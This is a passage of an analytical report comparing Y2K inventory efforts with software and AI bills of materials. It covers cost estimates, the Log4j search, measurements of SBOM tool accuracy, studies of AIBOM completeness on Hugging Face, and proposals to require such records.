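Cost estimates vary in scope and in how much is known about their methods. The federal figure below appears in Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). Brown and Campbell describe the methods behind the next three figures, and the others come from the Senate committee and the Cooperation Center.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it | Method |
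|---|---|---|---|
| $8.4 billion | US federal government, 1996–2000 | Office of Management and Budget | Official estimate, December 1999 |
| $65 billion | US companies and governments, 1998–2000 | Federal Reserve analysts | Company filings with the stock-market regulator for business spending; may be too low |
| $114 billion | US spending on information technology for Y2K, 1995–2001 | IDC, a market research company | Surveys of 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses |
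| About $100 billion | All US spending, 1995–2001 | Brown and Campbell | Judgement from the two estimates above; likely range $50–150 billion |
| $150–225 billion | All US spending | Gartner, a research company | Not given |
| $200 billion | Private spending worldwide | International Y2K Cooperation Center | Not given |
| $320 billion | Worldwide spending | IDC | Not given |
| $500 billion | Worldwide spending | A *Newsweek* journalist | Not given |

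The $100 billion figure is the most useful because it came with an explanation of its sources and possible error. Companies had trouble separating Y2K work from ordinary maintenance and upgrades, which partly explains the wide range. Some of the money also went on new systems that organisations would have bought eventually. The worldwide totals are much less reliable. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that it is not well evidenced. Forecasts were no better. Gartner predicted that federal agencies would need $30 billion, more than three times the government's own estimate.

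IDC's survey-based estimate of $114 billion leaves out chips in non-IT equipment, so it omits much of the search that most resembles looking for embedded AI models.

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for finding the faults. Brown and Campbell say that searching for errors and testing the repairs took most of the money, while the repairs themselves were relatively cheap. Some experts put testing alone at up to half of the total cost. Finding and diagnosing faults was especially expensive for embedded chips. We can't calculate from these statements what percentage of the total was spent on finding faults.

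The railway company Union Pacific had 7,000 programs with 12 million lines of code, and expected to need 200,000 hours to convert them, or about an hour for every 60 lines. In 1996 the usual estimate for repairing business software was $1 to $2 a line, and people expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Automated tools later lowered the cost, to a few pennies a line according to the Cooperation Center. Those tools needed readable code, so they did little for the owners of sealed devices.

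### Whether the effort was necessary

The economist John Quiggin, the main academic sceptic, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending had been "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". Sceptics pointed to places that had done little to prepare and had few problems. *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column from January 2000, lists their examples as Italy, the former Soviet bloc and poorer countries. Quiggin's later retrospective, *Y2K*, adds that small businesses and schools often found the problem too hard and dealt with failures as they arose.

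In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Quiggin also made an argument that did not depend on comparing countries. He wrote that many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they finished their repairs, and that none had serious problems. This is good evidence about accounting software, which had to handle the new year early, but weaker evidence about embedded chips, because their clocks still read 1999. However, Brown and Campbell mention surveys in which most firms had already had some Y2K failures, generally temporary and fixable, which supports Quiggin's view that many faults were cheap to repair after they appeared.

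People who had worked on the problem drew the opposite conclusion from the quiet rollover. John Koskinen, the White House coordinator, argued in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that it showed the repairs had succeeded. But a quiet rollover would also be expected if there had been little to repair, so it cannot show which view is right. Koskinen and Thomas were partly judging their own work, while Quiggin had publicly predicted few critical problems.

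Faults found in tests are better evidence. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, they shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same thing at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Thomas picked these cases because they were striking, so they cannot show how common serious faults were, but they do show that the bug was real.

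One accident shows how sharing information could prevent a failure elsewhere. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366. It could not handle the resulting zero, and the plant shut down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software. Its staff heard about the shutdown in time to take manual control, which saved millions of dollars. They could do this without finding the fault, but somebody had to know that both plants used the same software.

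This help makes the comparison between countries much less convincing. A country that started late could install corrected products, use better tools and read other people's test results. The Senate committee also credited multinational companies' repairs to their plants abroad and late repairs that outsiders had not noticed. Many countries turned their clocks back. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) added that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Some still had problems, such as The Gambia, which had power cuts and failures in its transport, customs, tax and treasury systems.

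The Cooperation Center tried to compare countries more fairly by dividing each one's spending by its number of telephone lines, which it used as a proxy for automated systems because there was little reliable data on those. Its index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Late starters' lower costs explain some of that gap, and differences in how visible the spending was might also contribute, but telephone lines are too crude a measure to show whether Sweden spent too much.

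The sceptics are probably right that organisations spent too much searching embedded equipment, given how few serious faults they found. But an owner in 1997 could not have known which devices were safe to ignore, and late starters could skip much of the search only because others had already done it. The case for repairing business software is stronger, because much of it used dates constantly, and the Cooperation Center thought many financial systems would have stopped completely without repairs. Quiggin complained that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the problem, and that gap weakens the arguments on both sides.

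### Why the quiet rollover was a poor test of inventories

Y2K left many organisations with better inventories. According to the Cooperation Center, most had no complete inventory of their systems beforehand, and many listed their critical systems for the first time. Thomas recalls a meeting of 60 departmental computing directors from one large British group, none of whom was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. The Senate committee says even the Pentagon had not known how many mission-critical systems it had.

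But an improved inventory could still have large gaps. The rollover would expose a missing device only if it had a date fault that somebody noticed. Suppose a hospital had 10,000 devices and left 2,000 off its list. If 2% of the missing devices were faulty, 40 would fail. At Kraft's rate, about seven would. At the committee's rate of 0.001%, treating each device as a single chip, the expected number is 0.02, so the hospital would almost certainly see nothing wrong despite having missed a fifth of its equipment. The withdrawal of an AI model would be a harsher test, because it would affect every application that still called the withdrawn version, whether or not the application was on the list.

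Neither the Senate committee nor the Cooperation Center reported a second search of any site to measure how much the first had missed. Some companies paid for independent audits of their Y2K work, but the results rarely became public. Barton reported that the auditors in New Zealand did not want to be named because they feared being blamed if something went wrong.

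## Tests of software bills of materials

The Y2K record contains no count of what the search missed, but researchers have made such counts for software. Anyone with a program's source code can compare it with the program's software bill of materials (SBOM) and see which components the list leaves out. Good SBOMs would also have been useful in one real emergency, the search for a faulty component called Log4j in December 2021.

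### What the list contains

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. Someone who needs to keep a log or recognise a face downloads a package that does it, and that package usually needs other packages in turn. These packages are the program's dependencies. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists them and shows which ones need which, usually in the SPDX or CycloneDX format.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, print part of an SBOM for deepface, an open-source face-recognition project. One of its entries contains these details:

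| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Author | Tim Esler |
| Name | facenet-pytorch |
| Version | 2.5.3 |
| Licence | MIT |
| Package URL | pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 |

The package URL is a single string that a computer can look up. It contains the package's name, its version and the public library that holds it (here PyPI, the main one for Python). The top of the file gives the date and the tool that made the list. The entry identifies a package of code but not the weights of any model the code loads, which is why some people want a separate AI bill of materials.

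The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries set out what every SBOM should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. For each component, they ask for the producer, name, version, licence, at least one identifier and its relationship to other components. They also ask for a hash, a short code computed from the component's file, which lets a recipient check that two files are identical. The SBOM should include dependencies of dependencies at every level and say whether any missing detail is unknown or deliberately withheld.

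### How tools make the list and match it to known faults

A tool can make an SBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a working program. Before the build, it can read the source files and the project's own declarations. During the build, it can record what goes into the program. Afterwards, it can examine only the finished program, where it looks for embedded descriptions, stretches of text and other traces of known components (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, *TAIBOM*, 2025). Customers who buy commercial software can usually make an SBOM only from the finished program.

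The quality of a list made from source files depends heavily on which files the tool reads. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, distinguish project files from lock files. A developer writes a project file, which lists the packages the program needs directly, often with a range of acceptable versions, such as 1.2.1 to 1.5.3. A package manager, which fetches the packages, can then write a lock file with the exact version of everything it installed, including dependencies of dependencies.

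To find known faults, a scanner looks up each name and version from the SBOM in a public database, which gives the range of versions that each fault affects. When somebody announces a new fault, a customer can also search all its stored SBOMs for the affected component. Both searches depend on consistent naming. Wang and colleagues found that one tool put "pip:" in front of some package names and others did not, so a search for the exact name could miss a component that was on the list.

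### The search for Log4j

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that turned out to let attackers take control of systems. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the fault on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. The fault became public on 9 December. Five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

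The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government set up the Board to investigate major computer security incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals over 90 days.

Every organisation had to find all its systems that contained a vulnerable version of Log4j, including those whose owners had never heard of it. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, which companies then built into products. By the time a product reached a customer, often nobody involved knew that it contained Log4j, which was hard to find with common scanning methods. Apache had no list of users, which is normal for free software. Many organisations had to wait for their suppliers to investigate and issue a fix.

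On 13 December CISA opened a public list of affected products, to which researchers and suppliers contributed. It served much the same purpose as the electricity companies' shared Y2K results, but customers still had to know which products they owned. On 17 December CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the fault. Researchers were still finding faults in Log4j and Apache was releasing further upgrades, so a newly repaired system might need another repair, and an inventory that listed Log4j without its version was not much help.

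One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, including repairs as well as the search. That is roughly what 16 people work in a year. According to the Board, such efforts often took weeks or months and delayed other important work. Many organisations had not repaired every copy when the report came out in July 2022, and the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but many organisations did not collect the information that would have revealed one.

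The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but SBOMs do not seem to have been the reason. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported using one to find Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automated tools for the people receiving SBOMs.

Log4j was an early test, however. The US government had published its first list of minimum contents for an SBOM only five months before the emergency, and the Board did not say how many of the affected products had one. The case is therefore good evidence of how much work a search takes without usable SBOMs, but weak evidence of how much good ones would help.

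### Different tools, different lists

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of the recent experiments. In October 2024 they tested six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular open-source projects written in C/C++, Java or Python, and a year later they repeated the test with newer versions of the tools. They measured the agreement between each pair of tools by dividing the number of packages the two lists shared by the length of the longer list. If one tool listed 100 packages and another listed 80, and 40 of them matched, the agreement was 40%.

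Average agreement was 8% for C/C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python in 2024, and 7%, 9% and 8% in 2025. Agreement therefore did not improve significantly in this experiment, although CISA says that SBOM tools have advanced far beyond those of 2021, which may be true of their features. On average, the newer and older versions of the same tool matched on only about half of the packages. An organisation that updates its SBOM tool may therefore get a very different list even though its software has not changed.

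Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tools and the method. One of the six tools, ScanCode, found almost no dependencies in Python projects, but leaving it out raises average agreement on those projects only from 10% to about 13%. The rule for matching packages mattered more for some pairs of tools. Wang and colleagues counted two packages as a match only if they had the same name and similar enough versions and package URLs. When they required only the same name, agreement between two of the tools on C/C++ projects rose from 3% to 76%, but for most pairs the change made little difference.

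Low agreement does not show which list is right, so Wang and colleagues made their own list for 100 small Python projects by reading the declarations and the code, with two of them checking every entry. They found 660 packages and compared each tool's output with their list.

| Tool | Projects with a usable SBOM | Coverage: real packages that the tool found | Accuracy: listed packages that were real |
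|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom | 36 | 58.5% | 73.8% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 43.0% | 29.8% |
| sbom-tool | 100 | 24.4% | 14.5% |
| ort | 84 | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| Syft | 100 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| ScanCode | 100 | None found | None found |

The best result, from GitHub's gh-sbom, rests on only 36 projects. The accuracy figures may be too low, because the handmade list included only dependencies that the researchers could establish from the project, so a deeper dependency that a tool correctly found could count as an error. Poor record-keeping by the projects is a more likely cause of the low coverage, which the limits of the list don't explain. Developers had not stated a version for 74% of the packages, and some had put their declarations in files with unusual names.

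Zhou and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result. They studied 2,414 open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, and ran two tools, Trivy and Syft, on lock files. The tools produced identical lists for every project tested, and the lists contained every package and version in the lock file. Syft found 12% of packages in the other experiment, which used a different version of the tool.

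Zhou and colleagues also used the lock files as the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that the tools can copy a lock file faithfully, not that the file matches the software a customer is running. Only 741 of the projects, or 31%, had a lock file to begin with. The researchers tried to generate the missing ones and succeeded for 96% of the Rust projects but only 19% of the Python projects. A newly generated lock file also contains the versions that the package manager would install today, which may differ from those in a product built two years ago. Both tools produced empty SBOMs from package-lock.json, a lock file used by JavaScript projects, despite their stated support for it.

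The two experiments are compatible if the main problem is the information that the tools receive. *Mind the Gap* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that tools disagreed more when a project had no lock file and that some SBOMs came out empty. But it also traced much of the disagreement to deliberate choices by the tools' makers, because the standards do not define exactly which dependencies to list. Two tools could therefore both work as intended and still produce different lists. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) argues that researchers had been assessing tools without first settling what counts as a component.

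Lock files cannot help with software installed without a package manager. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) describes a study of more than 3,500 container images, which bundle a program with what it needs to run. Of these images, 51% contained packages installed by hand, and well-known SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. Downloaded model weights can enter a system in the same way.

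These experiments used public code and images. A commercial supplier that controls its own build process might do better, but its customers usually can't check, and earlier research gives them little reason to trust the result. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a study of web and system software in which no tool was complete and accurate across different projects. Another study in the review found that attackers might be able to manipulate an SBOM's contents by exploiting the way tools read project files.

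### Missed faults and false alarms

If a component is missing from an SBOM, the scanner has nothing to look up, so it gives no warning. CISA's guidance says customers should be able to conclude that a new fault does not affect them if the faulty component isn't on the list. With a tool that finds 43% of packages, a search for a package that is present would fail more than half the time. None of the tools Wang and colleagues tested came close to supporting that conclusion.

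Even complete lists can produce many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues made SBOMs from lock files, ran two vulnerability scanners on them, and checked the results for 16 projects by hand. Of the 113 vulnerabilities the scanners reported in those projects, the researchers confirmed 9 and judged 104 (92%) to be false alarms, mainly because a project contained the faulty component but never used the faulty part of it. Sixteen projects are too few to give a reliable rate for software in general, but anyone who has to investigate about 12 false alarms for every real fault will be tempted to stop reading the scanners' reports.

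In most of these false alarms, the SBOM correctly listed the component, but the scanner could not determine whether its presence mattered. Kraft had a similar problem with its controllers before 2000. Zhou and colleagues report that tracing which parts of a program call which others removed 62% of the false alarms. A supplier can also tell its customers, in a standard message, that a fault does not affect a product, but the supplier has to do the analysis and the customers have to trust it.

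### How many organisations use SBOMs

Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing SBOMs or planning to. This probably overstates adoption because it includes organisations that were only planning to implement them. The Linux Foundation also developed SPDX, one of the two main formats, so respondents may have been unusually interested in SBOMs. The figure does not measure how many suppliers give SBOMs to their customers.

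There is even less evidence about whether buyers use SBOMs. CISA wrote in 2026 that more organisations were generating, sharing and analysing them, but that is not a count of customers who use them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's interviews are more direct evidence, but they date from 2022. The survey would not distinguish a customer that stores hundreds of SBOMs where nobody can search them from one that checks them every day.

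Large buyers can at least make suppliers produce software bills of materials. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that companies interested in Golden Dome, a US missile-defence programme, will need to document components throughout their supply chains.

### The rules in late 2026

The US has detailed guidance on SBOMs but no general rule that federal agencies must demand them from suppliers. On 29 July 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 list of minimum elements. The new list describes what organisations should ask for if they want an SBOM, but it creates no new requirements.

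The government also abandoned a related purchasing rule in 2026, which had required agencies to collect a form in which software suppliers stated that they followed secure development practices. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) cancelled the rule on 23 January. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal purchasing policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the general federal purchasing regulations.

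Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may also require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the contract should require an SBOM of the software actually running. This SBOM could be difficult to keep current. CISA warns that cloud software changes so often that sending a new SBOM for every change might overwhelm both the supplier and the customer.

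The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to put an SBOM in their technical documentation. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including the SBOM requirement, apply from 11 December 2027.

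The Act may help regulators more than customers, because manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but need not give it to buyers. The SBOM need only cover top-level dependencies, the packages that a product uses directly, so a manufacturer could comply with a list that left out a copy of Log4j several layers down. CISA asks for every layer, but its guidance is voluntary.

### Lists made for compliance

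Critics object that suppliers will produce SBOMs to satisfy a rule and that nobody will read them. Vought made a similar complaint in his memorandum, saying that the cancelled purchasing rule "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He was criticizing the old process as a whole, not SBOMs in particular, and the memorandum still allows agencies to request them.

In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote that SAFECode, the software industry association he directs, had not found the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. This counters the complaint that the process was a burden, but it doesn't show that agencies learned anything from the forms they collected.

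The experiments give the objection more support. Even ScanCode, which found none of the 660 packages, filled in every field that the SBOM formats make mandatory, as did the other five tools that Wang and colleagues tested. Software that checks only the format would accept ScanCode's lists. TechInformed's headline *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* makes the same criticism of CISA's new guidance. *Mind the Gap* found that the tools it tested never filled in the mandatory supplier field, and warned that manufacturers could break the EU's rules without being able to tell.

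Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* proposes replacing paperwork with evidence that developers' systems collect automatically and continuously. Sonatype sells software for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the proposal fits the experimental results. A supplier that generates an SBOM from the lock file at every build avoids much of the guesswork that produced the worst lists, and its SBOM is updated when the software changes.

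An SBOM may be most useful when a serious vulnerability in a widely used component is disclosed, as on 9 December 2021, even if nobody reads it on an ordinary day. The customer must then be able to search all its SBOMs at once. It also needs its own record of where it has installed each product, because a supplier's SBOM lists only what is inside the product. The customer can test both in advance by choosing a component it knows is in several of its products, asking staff to find every copy, and recording how long they take and how many they miss.

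## Measurements of AI bills of materials

The SBOM for deepface identified a package of code but not the weights that the code loads. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to fill that gap. It lists the software along with each model's identity and exact version, the parent model it was derived from, the datasets behind it and the outside services that the system calls. A customer who searched these lists for Kimi K2.5 could find a code editor whose model went by another name.

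### How the formats describe a model

Both main SBOM formats can now list AI models. CycloneDX lists a model as a component, alongside code packages, and attaches details from its model card, the document in which a publisher describes a model's purpose, training and limitations. SPDX 3.0 has separate records for models and datasets and can link them, for example to show that a model was trained on a particular dataset. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, explain that SPDX also records the licence a publisher declares separately from the one the SBOM's author concludes is correct. If the licence is unclear, their software enters "NoAssertion".

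Suppose an insurer has taken an open-weight model and trained it further to screen claims. An entry for this invented model might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Machine-learning model |
| Name | claims-screener |
| Version | 2.1 |
| Producer | Example Insurance |
| Package URL | pkg:huggingface/example-insurance/claims-screener@2.1 |
| Hash of the weights | 9f2c41… |
| Parent model | open-base-7b, version 1.0, from Example Lab |
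| Datasets | Closed claims, 2019–2024 (confidential) |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 |
| Known limitations | Not tested on commercial policies |

If Example Lab announced a fault in open-base-7b, someone searching for affected models could find this entry only through its parent-model row. A search by hash finds only exact copies, because further training changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, and compressing the model also changes the hash.

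### What the G7 and CISA ask for

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 minimum elements for AIBOMs. They fall into seven categories: the AIBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the working group asks for a name, version, date, producer, licence, hash, at least one identifier, a description and details of its training.

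The working group mentions the parent model only as an example of what a supplier might put in the model's description, alongside known weaknesses and intended uses, and not as a separate element. A supplier could fill in the description without naming the parent, or name it in a sentence that a search program might misread. The working group does ask elsewhere for relationships between software components, including cases where one is largely derived from another, and a careful supplier might record the parent there. It also mentions outside services only as an example, under the system's data flows.

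Under the G7 working group's list, a supplier can name several producers for one model, such as the company that first trained it and the one that trained it further. An entry for Composer 2 could therefore name both Cursor and Moonshot. CISA's SBOM guidance of July 2026 allows only one producer per component.

CISA helped write the G7 list, but its own guidance adds no elements for AI. It applies the ordinary SBOM elements to AI software and refers readers to the G7 document for more. CISA also allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. A supplier could argue that this exempts a file of model weights, though CISA probably did not intend that, since it counts AI systems among the possible components.

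### The Hugging Face study

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement of AIBOMs. It covers models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them. The researchers collected 2,942,466 public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. On each of these they ran a single tool, an AIBOM generator from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The generator reads what the publisher put on the model's page, turns it into a list in the CycloneDX format and scores the list out of 100 according to which fields it contains. The researchers did not fill in any gaps by hand.

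The average score was 54.3, and the best was 68.7, which 269 models reached. Every list earned full marks for its required structure, which is worth 20 points before penalties. The other fields varied much more:

| Information | Share of the 97,940 lists |
|---|---|
| Required structure, such as format and serial number | 100% |
| Model name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Any text in the description field | 99.99% |
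| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |
| Parent model | Not reported |

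A count of filled fields can be misleading. Almost every list had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text.

The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every list. Publishers often state a model's intended use in its model card, so it is hard to believe that none did so for nearly 98,000 models. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracted information may have affected which fields appeared. The empty fields are therefore poor evidence of what publishers left out. The figures for datasets and limitations are better evidence, because the generator evidently found this information on some pages.

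Publishers who documented one aspect of a model tended to document others. Among models with both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49% had technical limitations listed, compared with 7% of models with neither.

The study measured whether a field had an entry but didn't check that the entry was true. The researchers inspected 100 lists, but only to confirm that their scripts had recorded the generator's scores correctly. They also left out about 97% of the models on the site because few people had downloaded them, and those models may well have worse documentation.

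### How often publishers name the parent

Erfan and colleagues collected information about parent models but did not report how many lists named one. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestors of 148,729 models using the Hugging Face tag for naming a model's parent. This method could not find the parent if the publisher had left the tag out.

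Coverage is the share of derived models whose tags name their parent. Calculating it requires knowing how many models are derived, which can't be determined from the tags because a model without one may have been trained from scratch and have no parent to name. Suppose 30% of all models had the tag and every tag was correct. Publishers would have named the parent for 60% of derived models if half of all models were derived, but for only 33% if 90% were.

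Some publishers name the parent model in the text of the model card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often this happens, using 2,055 cases in which the parent was already known. A simple program listed every model named in each card's text, without using the card's tags. The list included the right parent in 54.3% of cases. When it did, the parent was almost always the first model named. A generator that read the text as well as the tags could therefore recover some missing parents. If a publisher has not named the parent anywhere, somebody has to recognise it from the model's weights or outputs.

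### Why a complete form is not a complete inventory

If a product contains five models and its supplier fully describes only one, every field on the list is full, but the list covers only 20% of the models. A program that checks the format would accept it, just as it would accept ScanCode's lists with none of the real packages. Erfan and colleagues could not have found this kind of gap, because they began with known models and made one list for each.

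An AIBOM could record a model's licence label correctly without showing a buyer that the licence text is missing. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three common open-source licences, all of which require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text. Only 4.2% of the models came with the full text.

With an AIBOM, as with an SBOM, the buyer still has to record where it has installed the product. Jewitt and colleagues instead looked for models in use by searching public code on GitHub for their exact names. They found the names in Python files from 194,674 projects, then checked whether the code loaded a model. The check confirmed this for 167,959 projects. The other 14% or so mentioned a model without using it in a way the check could recognise. An organisation could run the same search on its own code without an AIBOM, but the search would miss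 models inside purchased software and models saved under a new name.

### Tools that record how a model was made

If the training system kept the record, a publisher would have less to remember and less opportunity to mislead. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that does this. A developer uploads a dataset, a model to train and the settings. The platform runs the training, computes hashes of the input and output files, writes a CycloneDX list and signs it with a key that the developer does not hold. Anyone who receives the model can compute its hash and compare it with the signed record.

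If the developer started with somebody else's weights, the record contains the hash of the weights file, whatever name the developer gave it. But the platform has no record of how that file was made unless it also trained the earlier model. The team lists linking the records of successive models into a full family tree as future work.

Vandendriessche and colleagues timed the platform on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Writing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The record was also small compared with the model.

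The evidence on security is weaker. The team writes that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes, but the evaluation gives no detection rates. It mostly lists types of attack and explains how the design should resist them. The platform would accept a dataset in the right format even if its contents were deliberately misleading. The prototype also supports only certain prediction tasks on tables and images and does not let developers run their own code, so it couldn't have recorded the training of a model like Composer 2.

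AIGen, which Pepe and colleagues built, gives developers more freedom. It collects settings and results from MLflow, a program that logs training runs, and gathers other details from sites that host code, models and datasets. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, a language model drafts the text from the code and documents. AIGen then produces a list in the SPDX 3.0 format.

The team tested AIGen on eight open-source projects after adding MLflow to each. AIGen produced 124 fields, of which the team rated 59% perfect and 32% good, meaning they had minor omissions. Information copied from logs was consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. The team was grading its own tool and rated only the fields it had produced. The combined 91% is an estimate of those fields' accuracy and does not show how many models or datasets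 AIGen missed.

### What can change after release

A record of finished weights stays correct because the weights in that version don't change. A supplier whose product calls a hosted model has to describe something less stable. The supplier usually can't compute a hash because the weights are on someone else's machines, and the G7 working group tells suppliers in this position to mark the hash as unknown. The buyer then has to rely on the model's name and version.

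Suppose a supplier released a product in February 2026 that used the model name "gemini-flash-latest", and its AIBOM listed Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The AIBOM would have become wrong on 19 May, when Google redirected the name to Gemini 3.5 Flash. CISA asks for a new SBOM with each version or update of the software, but the supplier might not have issued one because its own software had not changed. A better AIBOM would have listed the name as a pointer, with the version it led to on a stated date. A buyer worried about Gemini 3.5 Flash would then know to ask the supplier whether the product now used it.

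The supplier of a product with a model router can list every model in the router's pool, but the buyer needs the logs to find out which model answered a particular request. The list also goes out of date whenever the cloud company changes the pool.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can also acquire new components while they run. Many connect to outside tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent may use a tool that its supplier did not know about when writing the AIBOM, and that tool may call another model. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adds that some agents exist only for as long as a task takes. Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AIBOMs but accept that no AIBOM can fully capture what such a system is doing at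 a particular moment.

Software can record some of these changes as they happen. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extended CycloneDX and wrote programs that log the models an analysis loads as it runs. They tested the system on a cancer-prediction task in a simulated secure research environment and compared it with handwritten records and an ordinary SBOM. Their main results include 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" and a 63% reduction in manual oversight, but neither figure measures the share of loaded models that the system detected. The method works best when the model loads on a machine the organisation controls. With a hosted model, it might record the call, but it could not inspect the weights that produced the answer.

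### Losses along the supply chain

A buyer may be several companies away from the one that runs the model. Suppose a bank buys claims software whose vendor has built in another company's document reader. The document reader uses a third company's language service, which runs the model. The bank can list the model only if all three suppliers pass on its identity.

If each of them does so 80% of the time, and their decisions are independent, the bank learns about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of such uses. The rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

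| Each supplier discloses | After one supplier | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% of the time | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

For 90% of uses to reach a buyer through three suppliers, each supplier would have to disclose about 96.5% of the time. But suppliers' decisions may not be independent. If vendors who disclose tend to buy from others who do, more than 51% of uses will reach the buyer. However, one company that doesn't disclose, near the start of many chains, could remove the same model from hundreds of buyers' lists. A search for that model would then find almost nothing, even though the average disclosure rate might still be fairly high.

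Jewitt and colleagues measured a related problem, the loss of copyright notices. Among models trained on datasets that came with the proper licence text and copyright notice, only 27.6% kept the notice. Among applications that used models with both, only 5.75% did. A developer who drops a notice might still tell a customer which model is inside, so these percentages can't replace the 80% in the example. But people were losing information that their licences required them to pass on, so 80% looks optimistic for information they are allowed to withhold.

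### Proposals to make suppliers keep records

Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs, and Leiserson propose two routes to an AIBOM requirement and want governments to pursue both at once. In the first, suppliers, buyers, researchers and officials would agree on a short set of minimum elements. Their memo includes a draft law that would give an official 540 days to finish the set and another 180 days to write it into government purchasing rules.

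Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with 21 fields for models and datasets. Unlike the G7 working group, they give the parent model its own field. They also separate a model's origin (the organisation that created it) from its supplier (the organisation that provided it). In Cursor's own records, Kimi K2.5 would have Moonshot as its origin and Fireworks AI as its supplier. They criticise some of the G7 elements, such as "security controls", as too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

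The second route could start immediately. A contract would require the supplier to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its AI system. The inventory would have to be good enough to allow a "timely assessment" when somebody discovers a new fault. The supplier would not have to share it, so the buyer would rely on the supplier's word. The draft clause also does not define "timely". A buyer could set a deadline in hours in the contract and occasionally test the supplier by asking which of its products contain a particular model version.

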